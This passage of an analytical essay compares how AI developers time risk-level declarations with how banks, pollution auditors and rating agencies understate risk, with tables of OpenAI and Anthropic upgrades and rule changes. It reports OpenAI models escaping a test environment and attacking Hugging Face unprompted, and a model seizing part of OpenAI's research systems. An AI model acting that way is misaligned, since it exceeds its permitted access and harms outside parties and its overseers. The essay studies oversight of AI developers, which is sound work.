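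A bank should raise its value-at-risk figure when markets become more volatile, but banks with little capital raised theirs less and more slowly. They could have done this through choices that each seem defensible, such as how many years of past prices to include. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined such choices and found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A developer makes similar choices when it decides how long to let a model work on a task or which tools to give it.

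Regulators do penalize banks whose losses exceed their figures too often. A bank with five or more excess losses in a year faces closer scrutiny, and its multiplier rises in steps from three to four. Banks just over this threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues think that banks under the threshold were careful to stay there, while those over it had already incurred much of the penalty and had less to lose. The banks over the threshold may also have had slightly worse models, but that alone is unlikely to produce such a large jump.

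If developers respond in the same way, they will find it hardest to assign a new risk level to the first model that reaches it. Once a company has built the safeguards for that level, placing the next model there is much less of a burden.

### How researchers found the bias

All three studies used a check that the bank did not control: later defaults, other banks' estimates for the same borrower, or daily trading losses. They also needed many cases. Any one of the low German estimates could have been an honest opinion, and the bias became clear only across about 238,000 loan records.

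AI has no close equivalent to any of these checks. The most useful substitute would probably be an outside group that ran the same tests on several companies' models and compared its results with the companies' own.

The bank studies mostly measure how low the banks' estimates were, rather than a delay like the declaration lag. But if risk is rising, an estimate that is always too low will also reach a threshold late. Suppose a developer's estimates of some measurable capability are always 25% too low. The developer will report reaching a threshold only when the true figure is a third above it. If the capability doubles every six months, the report will come about two and a half months late. This example is only illustrative, since nobody has measured such a bias at an AI company.

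### Factory inspectors in Gujarat

An outside assessor removes the most direct conflict of interest, but may depend on the company for work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from a private auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules offer some protection by limiting an auditing firm to three years in a row at the same factory and letting the regulator withdraw the firm's license for false reporting.

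These protections hadn't worked. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but the necessary measurements cost around $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half the factories, chosen at random, came under new rules:

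- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. It ranged from about $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

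The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to some of these factories too, to compare the two systems.

Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit.

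This bunching is the last of the four signs of a conflict of interest that the theory suggests, but the auditors' reports alone would not have proved a conflict. Factories might have cleaned up just enough to meet the limit, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. The backchecks ruled out both explanations because the real readings didn't bunch. The real readings also included more very low values than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently written down a number just under the limit without measuring anything, even for clean factories.

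A developer could also have an honest reason for bunching. It might limit a model's abilities until the model scored just below a threshold, which would make the model less dangerous. An outsider would need to repeat the tests to tell whether the developer had done this or had just chosen convenient results.

The new rules made auditors much more honest, though not completely honest. The share of particle readings just below the limit fell from 73% to 39%, while in backchecks at the same factories it was 14%. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories covered by the new rules, so the improvement came largely from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

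Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings account for part of the effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

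The way the regulator penalized factories probably explains this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's electricity or water made up less than 10% of its responses to readings below 1.5 times the limit, but over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit. So accurate reports changed what factories did mainly where the owners expected a serious penalty.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect the auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The rules also seem to depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't assigned at random. The experiment lasted only two years,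 and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors.

### Repeating a measurement and repeating a judgment

An engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Similarly, a second team can rerun an automated test of an AI model to check the developer's score. Repeat tests would make it risky for developers to invent results or report only the convenient ones. They would do much less to prevent delay by a developer that reports its scores honestly but takes months to decide that they amount to a higher risk level.

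Even a model's test scores depend more on the tester than pollution readings do. A skilled team may get more out of a model than a less skilled one, so an honest test can understate what the model can do. Paying testers for agreeing with a second team, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors, could therefore discourage them from finding something the other team had missed. Plosser and Santos raise a similar worry about comparing banks with each other, since a bank might report what it expects the others to report. For AI, rewarding testers for demonstrating dangerous abilities that others can reproduce would make more sense.

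Factories could also avoid the audit. Around 30% of those in the experiment filed no report in a given year, and the results suggest that these included some especially dirty ones. A developer can similarly avoid a difficult test by postponing it, and rules about who pays the tester don't prevent this.

Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, and colleges with the skills to check their work. Far fewer organizations can judge whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon, and those that can may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when learning about a client takes an auditor a lot of work. Proposals to assign AI auditors independently would have to allow for longer assignments, even though these give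 the auditor and the company more time to become close.

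## When AI developers have raised their risk levels

Nobody repeats AI developers' assessments the way engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings, so the record of increases in risk level is mostly what developers have chosen to announce. This record is short and begins in the spring of 2025. The table shows the first model at each higher level and the nearest equivalent from Google DeepMind. The last column is based on the developers' own accounts.

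| Level | First public warning | Level announced | Model and release | Wording | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards (weapons) | February 2025 | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, same day | Could not rule out the need | Ready at launch |
| OpenAI, High (biology) | June 2025 | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, same day | A precaution | Ready at launch |
| Google DeepMind, alert threshold (weapons) | None known | August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, same day | Alert reached, critical level not established | Extra protections at launch |
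| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | December 2025 | February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day | "Cannot rule out" | Ready at launch |
| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | "Cannot rule out," then "meets" | Unfinished in August, sufficient by September 1 |
| OpenAI, High (self-improvement) | None known | November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, same day | "Meets" | In place at launch |

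The table omits the date of the internal decision because companies hardly ever publish it. They also rarely say when a test first suggested that a model might belong at a higher level. Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate the declaration lag, though Astra is a partial exception.

### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under a "cannot rule out" standard, which required them if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model could help a novice make a weapon, as it had for earlier models, but it did not claim that Opus 4 could do so. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the safeguards when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet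 need them, because it expected that a model in the near future might.

OpenAI took a similar course in biology. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching High and announced more testing and stronger safeguards. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user, and as a precaution treated it as High. The June warning and OpenAI's December warning about cybersecurity both concerned future models in general, so they were more like a credit rating agency's negative outlook for a whole industry than a watchlist notice about one company.

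Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for weapons of mass destruction. It did not announce that either model had reached the critical level. These cases are at most partial increases in risk level, because the company has to do less when a model reaches an alert threshold than when it reaches a critical level.

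OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the first High level in cybersecurity in unusual detail. OpenAI staff looked at past cyberattacks that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering serious software flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI tested for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. This did not prove that it had a High capability, because a model could pass them and still fail against a well-defended target, but OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule the capability out.

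Anthropic's upgrades have been harder to date since it stopped assigning each model a risk level. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, broadly as it had with Opus 4. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new kinds of weapons; the opposite finding would have been a real upgrade.

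### Four weeks in August

When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it treated all three as High in cybersecurity and biology and none as High in self-improvement, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face breach together with an unreleased model. The right risk level for the models involved is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The company then added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

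Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI tested the model over a few days in early August and concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The company announced this conclusion the next day and said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organizations on further tests. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

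The declaration lag was therefore only a few days, if it began with those test results. It may have been longer, because a model gains abilities throughout its training. OpenAI hasn't said when it last tested an earlier version of Astra, or what it found.

By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new security rules, but OpenAI still had a significant number of tasks on hold. It was moving safety and alignment research into the more secure systems first. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at the company, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal." The article adds that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team behind its framework, which it described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. A company that hopes to sell shares soon has good reason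 to avoid both a scandal and a long delay, so it is hard to say how the possible listing affected the decision on Astra.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same document, that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Much of the new evidence came from Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, carried out without any ideas from the OpenAI experts supervising it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break into the browser, with up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in no more than 12 hours. However, an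 outside tester saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Those attacks took little more than two days in total, while OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets." The stricter security rules probably slowed testing, since they also applied to evaluations, and people had to check the results. But OpenAI also had a reason to wait, because it could then announce the danger and the remedy together. The wait probably did little harm, since the company had tightened its controls at once and had not yet released the model.

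OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Selected organizations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it in the following days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### What the Critical level cost

OpenAI has not published how much the risk level cost it in dollars. The level delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days, the time between the first announcement and the launch. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still testing the model in early August and could hardly have released it the next day.

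The effect on training is harder to isolate. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI held back its largest run for longer because of both the breach and the evidence about Astra. Nobody outside the company can say how long OpenAI would have delayed that run if it had rated Astra only High.

The 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the monitored models, so The Next Web overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine." If the monitored work took up half of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 10% to the total. OpenAI would also have done some of this monitoring without the new level, because it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new level extended monitoring to everything else Astra did with tools inside the company. At launch, OpenAI added similar monitoring of customers'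 use, at what it called a "significant compute cost."

Customers faced more interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that if the monitor flags a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review it and continue, but a task running through a company's own software stops. The restrictions on security work were mostly in place already. Defenders often write a small working attack to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, had completed only 5%. With special access, both completed at least 90%.

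The burden was therefore fairly mild for a Critical level. But OpenAI could not have known on August 7 that it would be able to release the model within four weeks. When it decided to announce its doubts, it had to consider that the delay might be much longer.

### Why upgrades come at launch

In five of the six cases in the table, the public learned of the new level on the day the model came out. In the other case, OpenAI announced Astra's level two days before releasing the model.

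A well-prepared developer would produce this pattern, because a company that followed its framework could release a model at a higher risk level only once the safeguards existed. Developers also usually announce a model's level at launch, in the system card that describes its abilities and risks. But the dates would look the same if a developer put off concluding that a model belonged at a higher level until the safeguards were finished and the conclusion would no longer delay the release.

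If a developer delayed raising a risk level, it may have rated an earlier model too low. The next table pairs the first model at each level with an earlier model that the developer had judged to be below that level.

| Level | Earlier model, judged below | First model at the level | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | About 12 weeks |
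| High, biology | o3, April 2025 | ChatGPT agent | About 13 weeks |
| High, cybersecurity | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex | About 7 weeks |
| Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8 weeks |
| High, self-improvement | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 11 weeks |

If the developer was right about the earlier model, any lag occurred inside the company, before the new model's release. If it misjudged that model, the upgrade came at least as late as the last column shows, so being late by one model would mean a lag of roughly two to three months. Nobody can say with confidence which rows, if any, contain such a mistake, because the test scores come from the developers and there is no agreed way to determine when a model crossed a threshold. Five or six cases are also far too few for the kind of statistics used to expose the German banks.

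GPT-5.2-Codex looks like the closest call. OpenAI said in February that this model had not been consistent enough for High. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks real web applications with known flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges, run three times each). The two models also did equally well on the test of finding and exploiting flaws, so the main test on which they could have differed clearly is the third, an attack on a simulated network.

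These scores make it plausible that GPT-5.2-Codex also belonged at High under a "cannot rule out" standard. If so, OpenAI raised the level seven weeks late, and it had warned in December that High was near. The scores don't show that OpenAI did anything improper, because any fixed cutoff will separate some models that are nearly the same.

A lag inside a company would be even harder to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, classes GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, remained below that level (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). OpenAI calls Astra its first "externally released" model to meet the threshold, according to passages from the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). An internal model might have met it earlier, though OpenAI has not said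 that one did. This possibility matters because the risk from self-improvement comes mainly from what a model does inside the company, where no launch date forces a decision about its level.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praises OpenAI for admitting the new level "rather than dodging." By November, though, the admission required little new work from OpenAI. High in self-improvement requires only strict security controls, and OpenAI had already built these because of Astra's Critical level in cybersecurity. The timing fits the idea that developers announce a level once they can easily meet its requirements, but it also fits ordinary progress from one model to the next.

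The Astra case allows a rough check of two of the theory's predictions, and neither check suggests conflict-driven delay. First, the theory predicts that developers will release bad news more slowly than good news. Developers normally publish both in the same system card, but OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra on August 7, before it disclosed its favorable findings on safeguards and self-improvement on September 1 and 3. Second, the theory predicts the longest delay for the level that burdens the developer most. For OpenAI that level is Critical, but it is the only level for which the company named a particular model in advance, and it did so before the safeguards were ready.

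The circumstances were unusual, however. OpenAI had already slowed its training because of the breach, so a further pause was less of a setback than it normally would be. Being caught concealing another cyber danger a few weeks after the first would also have been very damaging. In the terms of the earlier worked example, C was low and L was high, so even a purely self-interested developer might have disclosed the danger. OpenAI might have done the same in a quieter month, but one case isn't enough to show that.

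### Whether some upgrades came early

Until August 2026, developers made every upgrade in the table because they could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, or because an alert had gone off, not because they had shown that the model was above the threshold. Some of these models may therefore have received the higher level before they had the capability it describes. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote in February 2026, nine months after the company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, that strong evidence of high risk was still missing.

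The evidence behind OpenAI's High level in biology is similarly unsettled. In September 2026, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described applying the level to Astra as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the next version, found no distinct step up in biological capability.

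OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It based the cutoffs on how well human experts had done.

| Test | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

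OpenAI counts a model's refusal to answer as a success, since the model may know the answer and have learned not to give it. Astra passed the third test only because of this rule. OpenAI also suspects that the last two tests have become too easy to be informative. It could have argued that Astra was below High by citing the raw scores, which were above the cutoff on only two of the four tests, and its doubts about one of those two. It chose the more cautious interpretation instead, the opposite of what the banks did with their risk estimates.

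Whether such an upgrade is early depends on what the level means. If High means that the model can give a novice meaningful help with a weapon, OpenAI may have acted too soon. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, upgrading could be right years before anyone demonstrates a danger, so Opus 4's upgrade could have been on time even if the model was harmless. But the public then can't tell from the level alone whether a developer has found a danger or just failed to rule one out.

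An early upgrade is also weak evidence that a developer puts safety ahead of its own interests. Suppose, in the worked example, that the developer has already built the safeguards and upgrading now costs only $5 million. Self-interest alone would then lead it to upgrade when the probability is 1%. The early upgrades to ASL-3 and High came when the safeguards were ready, so self-interest may explain them too.

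The burden of a higher risk level does not fully explain when developers raise their levels, though. In September, OpenAI was less cautious about self-improvement than about biology. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI found that this was below its cutoff and that Astra did not reach High, and it did not apply the level as a precaution. Yet Astra was already under stricter security than that level requires. If Astra had reached High by then, OpenAI announced the level about eleven weeks late, though applying it earlier would have added very little burden. A cutoff in the wrong place would be a likelier reason for that delay than a wish to avoid the announcement.

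## Disputed levels, rewritten thresholds and testimony from inside a developer

A list of announced upgrades leaves out models that a developer kept at a lower level when others thought they belonged at a higher one. The clearest case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Four days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out the attack, several AI safety specialists said the models seemed to have reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI is supposed to halt development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

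### Whether the models in the breach were Critical

Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The table lists the conditions for each alongside what OpenAI and outside investigators have said about the breach.

| Way of reaching Critical | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Flaws "of all severity levels" | The models used several unknown flaws, but perhaps none of the most severe kind |
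| | In "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They broke into one company's systems and used a handful of accounts elsewhere |
| | No human intervention | Nobody directed the attack, and OpenAI did not know about it for a week |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | A novel strategy, from start to finish | The models got out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal data, partly through unknown flaws |
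| | Against "hardened targets" | OpenAI later described agents as able to "successfully attack hardened production environments" |
| | With only a high-level goal | OpenAI had set the models a cybersecurity test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face |

Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models were Critical. But he conceded that OpenAI could dispute this, because the Critical level might require some of the flaws to be more severe, such as ones that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A review of the framework's 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had found the Critical threshold for cybersecurity extremely high and the High threshold vague.

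Johnston's concession matters less than it seems to, because it concerns only the first way of reaching Critical. The breach probably doesn't meet that one anyway, since one company's systems are not "many." The breach fits the second way much better, and the second way has no condition about severity. OpenAI gives attacks that use newly discovered flaws as an example of novel operations. Its technical report on the breach used the word "hardened" for the kind of system the agents had shown they could attack.

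How much guidance the models had is less clear, because OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave them, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI could also argue that the attack shows what many agents can do together, which is more than one model can do alone. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to study the agents' behavior, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. But OpenAI did not make this distinction when it assessed Astra, which broke into a browser with help from up to 64 copies of itself.

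OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. Three days after the article appeared, OpenAI (2026) said it would review the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee after it finished investigating. In its August 7 announcement about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not name the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI had first published the High level for Sol on July 9, a day after the main attack began and well before the company knew about the attack.

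OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that it reads the definition strictly. It did not announce that Astra met the threshold until the model had taken control of a hardened operating system, the kind of access Johnston had in mind. On that reading, High was a defensible level for the models involved in the breach. But OpenAI had first warned about Astra because it could not rule out Critical, and it is hard to see how the company could have ruled out Critical for the research model in late July.

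The higher level would have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access. It would have been far more disruptive for Sol, the company's new flagship. Sol played a smaller part in the breach, which is a legitimate reason to put it at a lower level, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so.

If the breach was the first strong evidence of a Critical capability at OpenAI, the declaration lag was longer than the few days that Astra's own tests suggest. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20, and 18 days later it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a different model. OpenAI may also have had an earlier warning about Astra on July 19, when, by its account, a model from the same family took control of part of its research systems in a separate test. That model had different later training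 and used material left over from the earlier attack, so its success is only weak evidence about Astra.

Some of the delay came before July 20. The activity that led to the breach began in May, and Forlini quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI failed to notice this bad news rather than withholding it, though a developer decides how closely to watch its models.

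Even so, 18 days is short beside S&P's half-year lag on downgrades.

### A higher level without one of its safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project agreed with the rating but accused OpenAI of leaving out one of the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI disagreed that the safeguard was required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The accusation had legal weight because California's law, SB 53, requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

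OpenAI lists the risks of each level in one column of a table and the safeguards in the next. For High in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. A misaligned model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them. In the risks column, OpenAI says that a model at this level could get around the company's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

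OpenAI interpreted the condition in the risks column, long-range autonomy, as applying to the safeguard too. It had not found long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, so it considered the safeguard unnecessary. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led the benchmarks for working alone on long tasks.

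The text favors the Midas Project's reading over OpenAI's. The safeguards column has its own conditions, such as large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could have put the autonomy condition there if it had meant to. OpenAI's reading still has some logic, because the safeguard is meant for the danger the condition describes.

OpenAI also used two standards of proof for the same model. It raised the model's risk level without what it called "definitive evidence" of a High capability. But it left out the safeguard because the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, which the company admits it has no definitive way to measure. A "cannot rule out" standard for autonomy would probably have required the safeguard.

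Johnston returned to the argument in July, after the Hugging Face breach. He told Nolan that the model that attacked the company clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now." According to The Next Web, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring that model. METR and Redwood Research found 1,200 agents exchanging messages in the tests, which weakens a reply OpenAI could make, that the research model's use was not large-scale because only a few staff used it. GPT-5.3-Codex was not involved in the breach, so the breach does not show whether that model needed the safeguard in February.

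The dispute shows that the date of an upgrade can be misleading, because a developer can raise a level promptly and still delay a burdensome part of what the level requires. Similarly, a bank could leave a borrower's interest rate unchanged after a rating agency downgraded the borrower.

### Changes to the rules as models approached them

A developer can also avoid a late upgrade by moving the threshold, or make an upgrade easier by reducing its own requirements for the next level. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their rules close to an important decision about a model.

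| Date | Change | Nearby decision or event |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six | It had finished its latest round three days late |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic promises to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moves to stronger safeguards | It activates ASL-3 seven weeks later |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework and loosens its rule on releases | It releases its first High model three months later |
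| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from ASL-3 security | It activates ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic replaces its AI R&D-4 threshold | It had found Claude Opus 4.6 below that threshold two weeks earlier |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It finds Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in November |

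The first change can lengthen the declaration lag, because if a model passes a threshold just after a round of tests, up to six months can now go by before the next round, instead of three. Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. It also disclosed that it had missed the deadline, which few outsiders could have discovered.

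The March 2025 promise replaced an older one. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the policy had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* called this a broken commitment and criticized the company's public list of versions for not clearly mentioning it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change. Without warning tests for the next level, a developer is more likely to notice late that a model is close to it.

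OpenAI's revision of April 2025 changed what it measured and what it would release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk. It would now release a High model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change for High models was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with political misuse through its terms of service. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive." Under the old rules, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests would have been Critical, a level OpenAI no longer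 has to declare for persuasion.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic made what it called a minor edit to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The edit extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky later explained that some colleagues had understood ASL-3 to mean that even a skilled employee with authorized access could not steal a model. He thought that level of security was unrealistic in the time Anthropic turned out to have. His explanation is close to what a critic would say, which is that Anthropic lowered the standard to one it could meet by launch day.

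The edit reduced C, the cost of upgrading in the earlier worked example. Under the stricter standard, Anthropic would have had more reason to postpone Opus 4 or to conclude that the model didn't need ASL-3. The upgrade came on time, but with less protection than the stricter standard required.

The change of February 2026 is harder to judge. Before then, a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold, two years of AI progress in one, is much higher. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously used it to define the next level up, AI R&D-5. Anthropic also dropped the requirement that, at AI R&D-4, it prepare an "affirmative case," an argument that it had identified and dealt with the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own.

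Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because it objected to stopping alone and partly because its strict commitments discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but came to see it more favorably. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new public reports, and they note that some people trust Anthropic less as a result of the change.

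There is evidence that Opus 4.6 did not prompt the change, although the two-week gap looks suspicious. Karnofsky says that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before Anthropic assessed that model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so it was already doing part of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required. Because of the rewrite, however, outsiders will never learn how promptly Anthropic would have declared AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 was close enough to the old threshold that it was hard to rule out that the model had crossed it, and any later model that passed the old threshold would still have much further to go to reach the new one.

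Anthropic said it reworded the threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern." This could describe a correction or a loosening. The best evidence would be an assessment of the same model under both wordings. If Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold under both, the edit did not affect its level.

Some of Anthropic's edits strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, it gave its outside trustees the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI's pending rewrite will probably attract the most suspicion, because one of its models has already reached the top risk level.

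Rating agencies also change their standards, but often without announcing it. Sifodaskalakis needed many years of ratings and bank data to detect the shift in Moody's and S&P's standards for banks around the 2008 crisis. Anthropic's edits are easier to see because it publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy. The effect of these edits is harder to measure, because a threshold may apply to only one or two models before the developer changes it again.

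Credit rating agencies also have less control than AI developers over the consequences of their decisions. Regulators, investors and loan contracts largely determine what a downgrade costs a borrower. An AI developer sets both the threshold for a risk level and the requirements that apply once a model reaches it, so it can relax the requirements without changing the threshold, as Anthropic did eight days before it activated ASL-3.

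### Pressure inside Anthropic

The timing of an edit is weak evidence of motive, but Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has written that when assessing models under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that they lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, he wrote, because the policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone, with little visible benefit to the public. He did not think that Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls."

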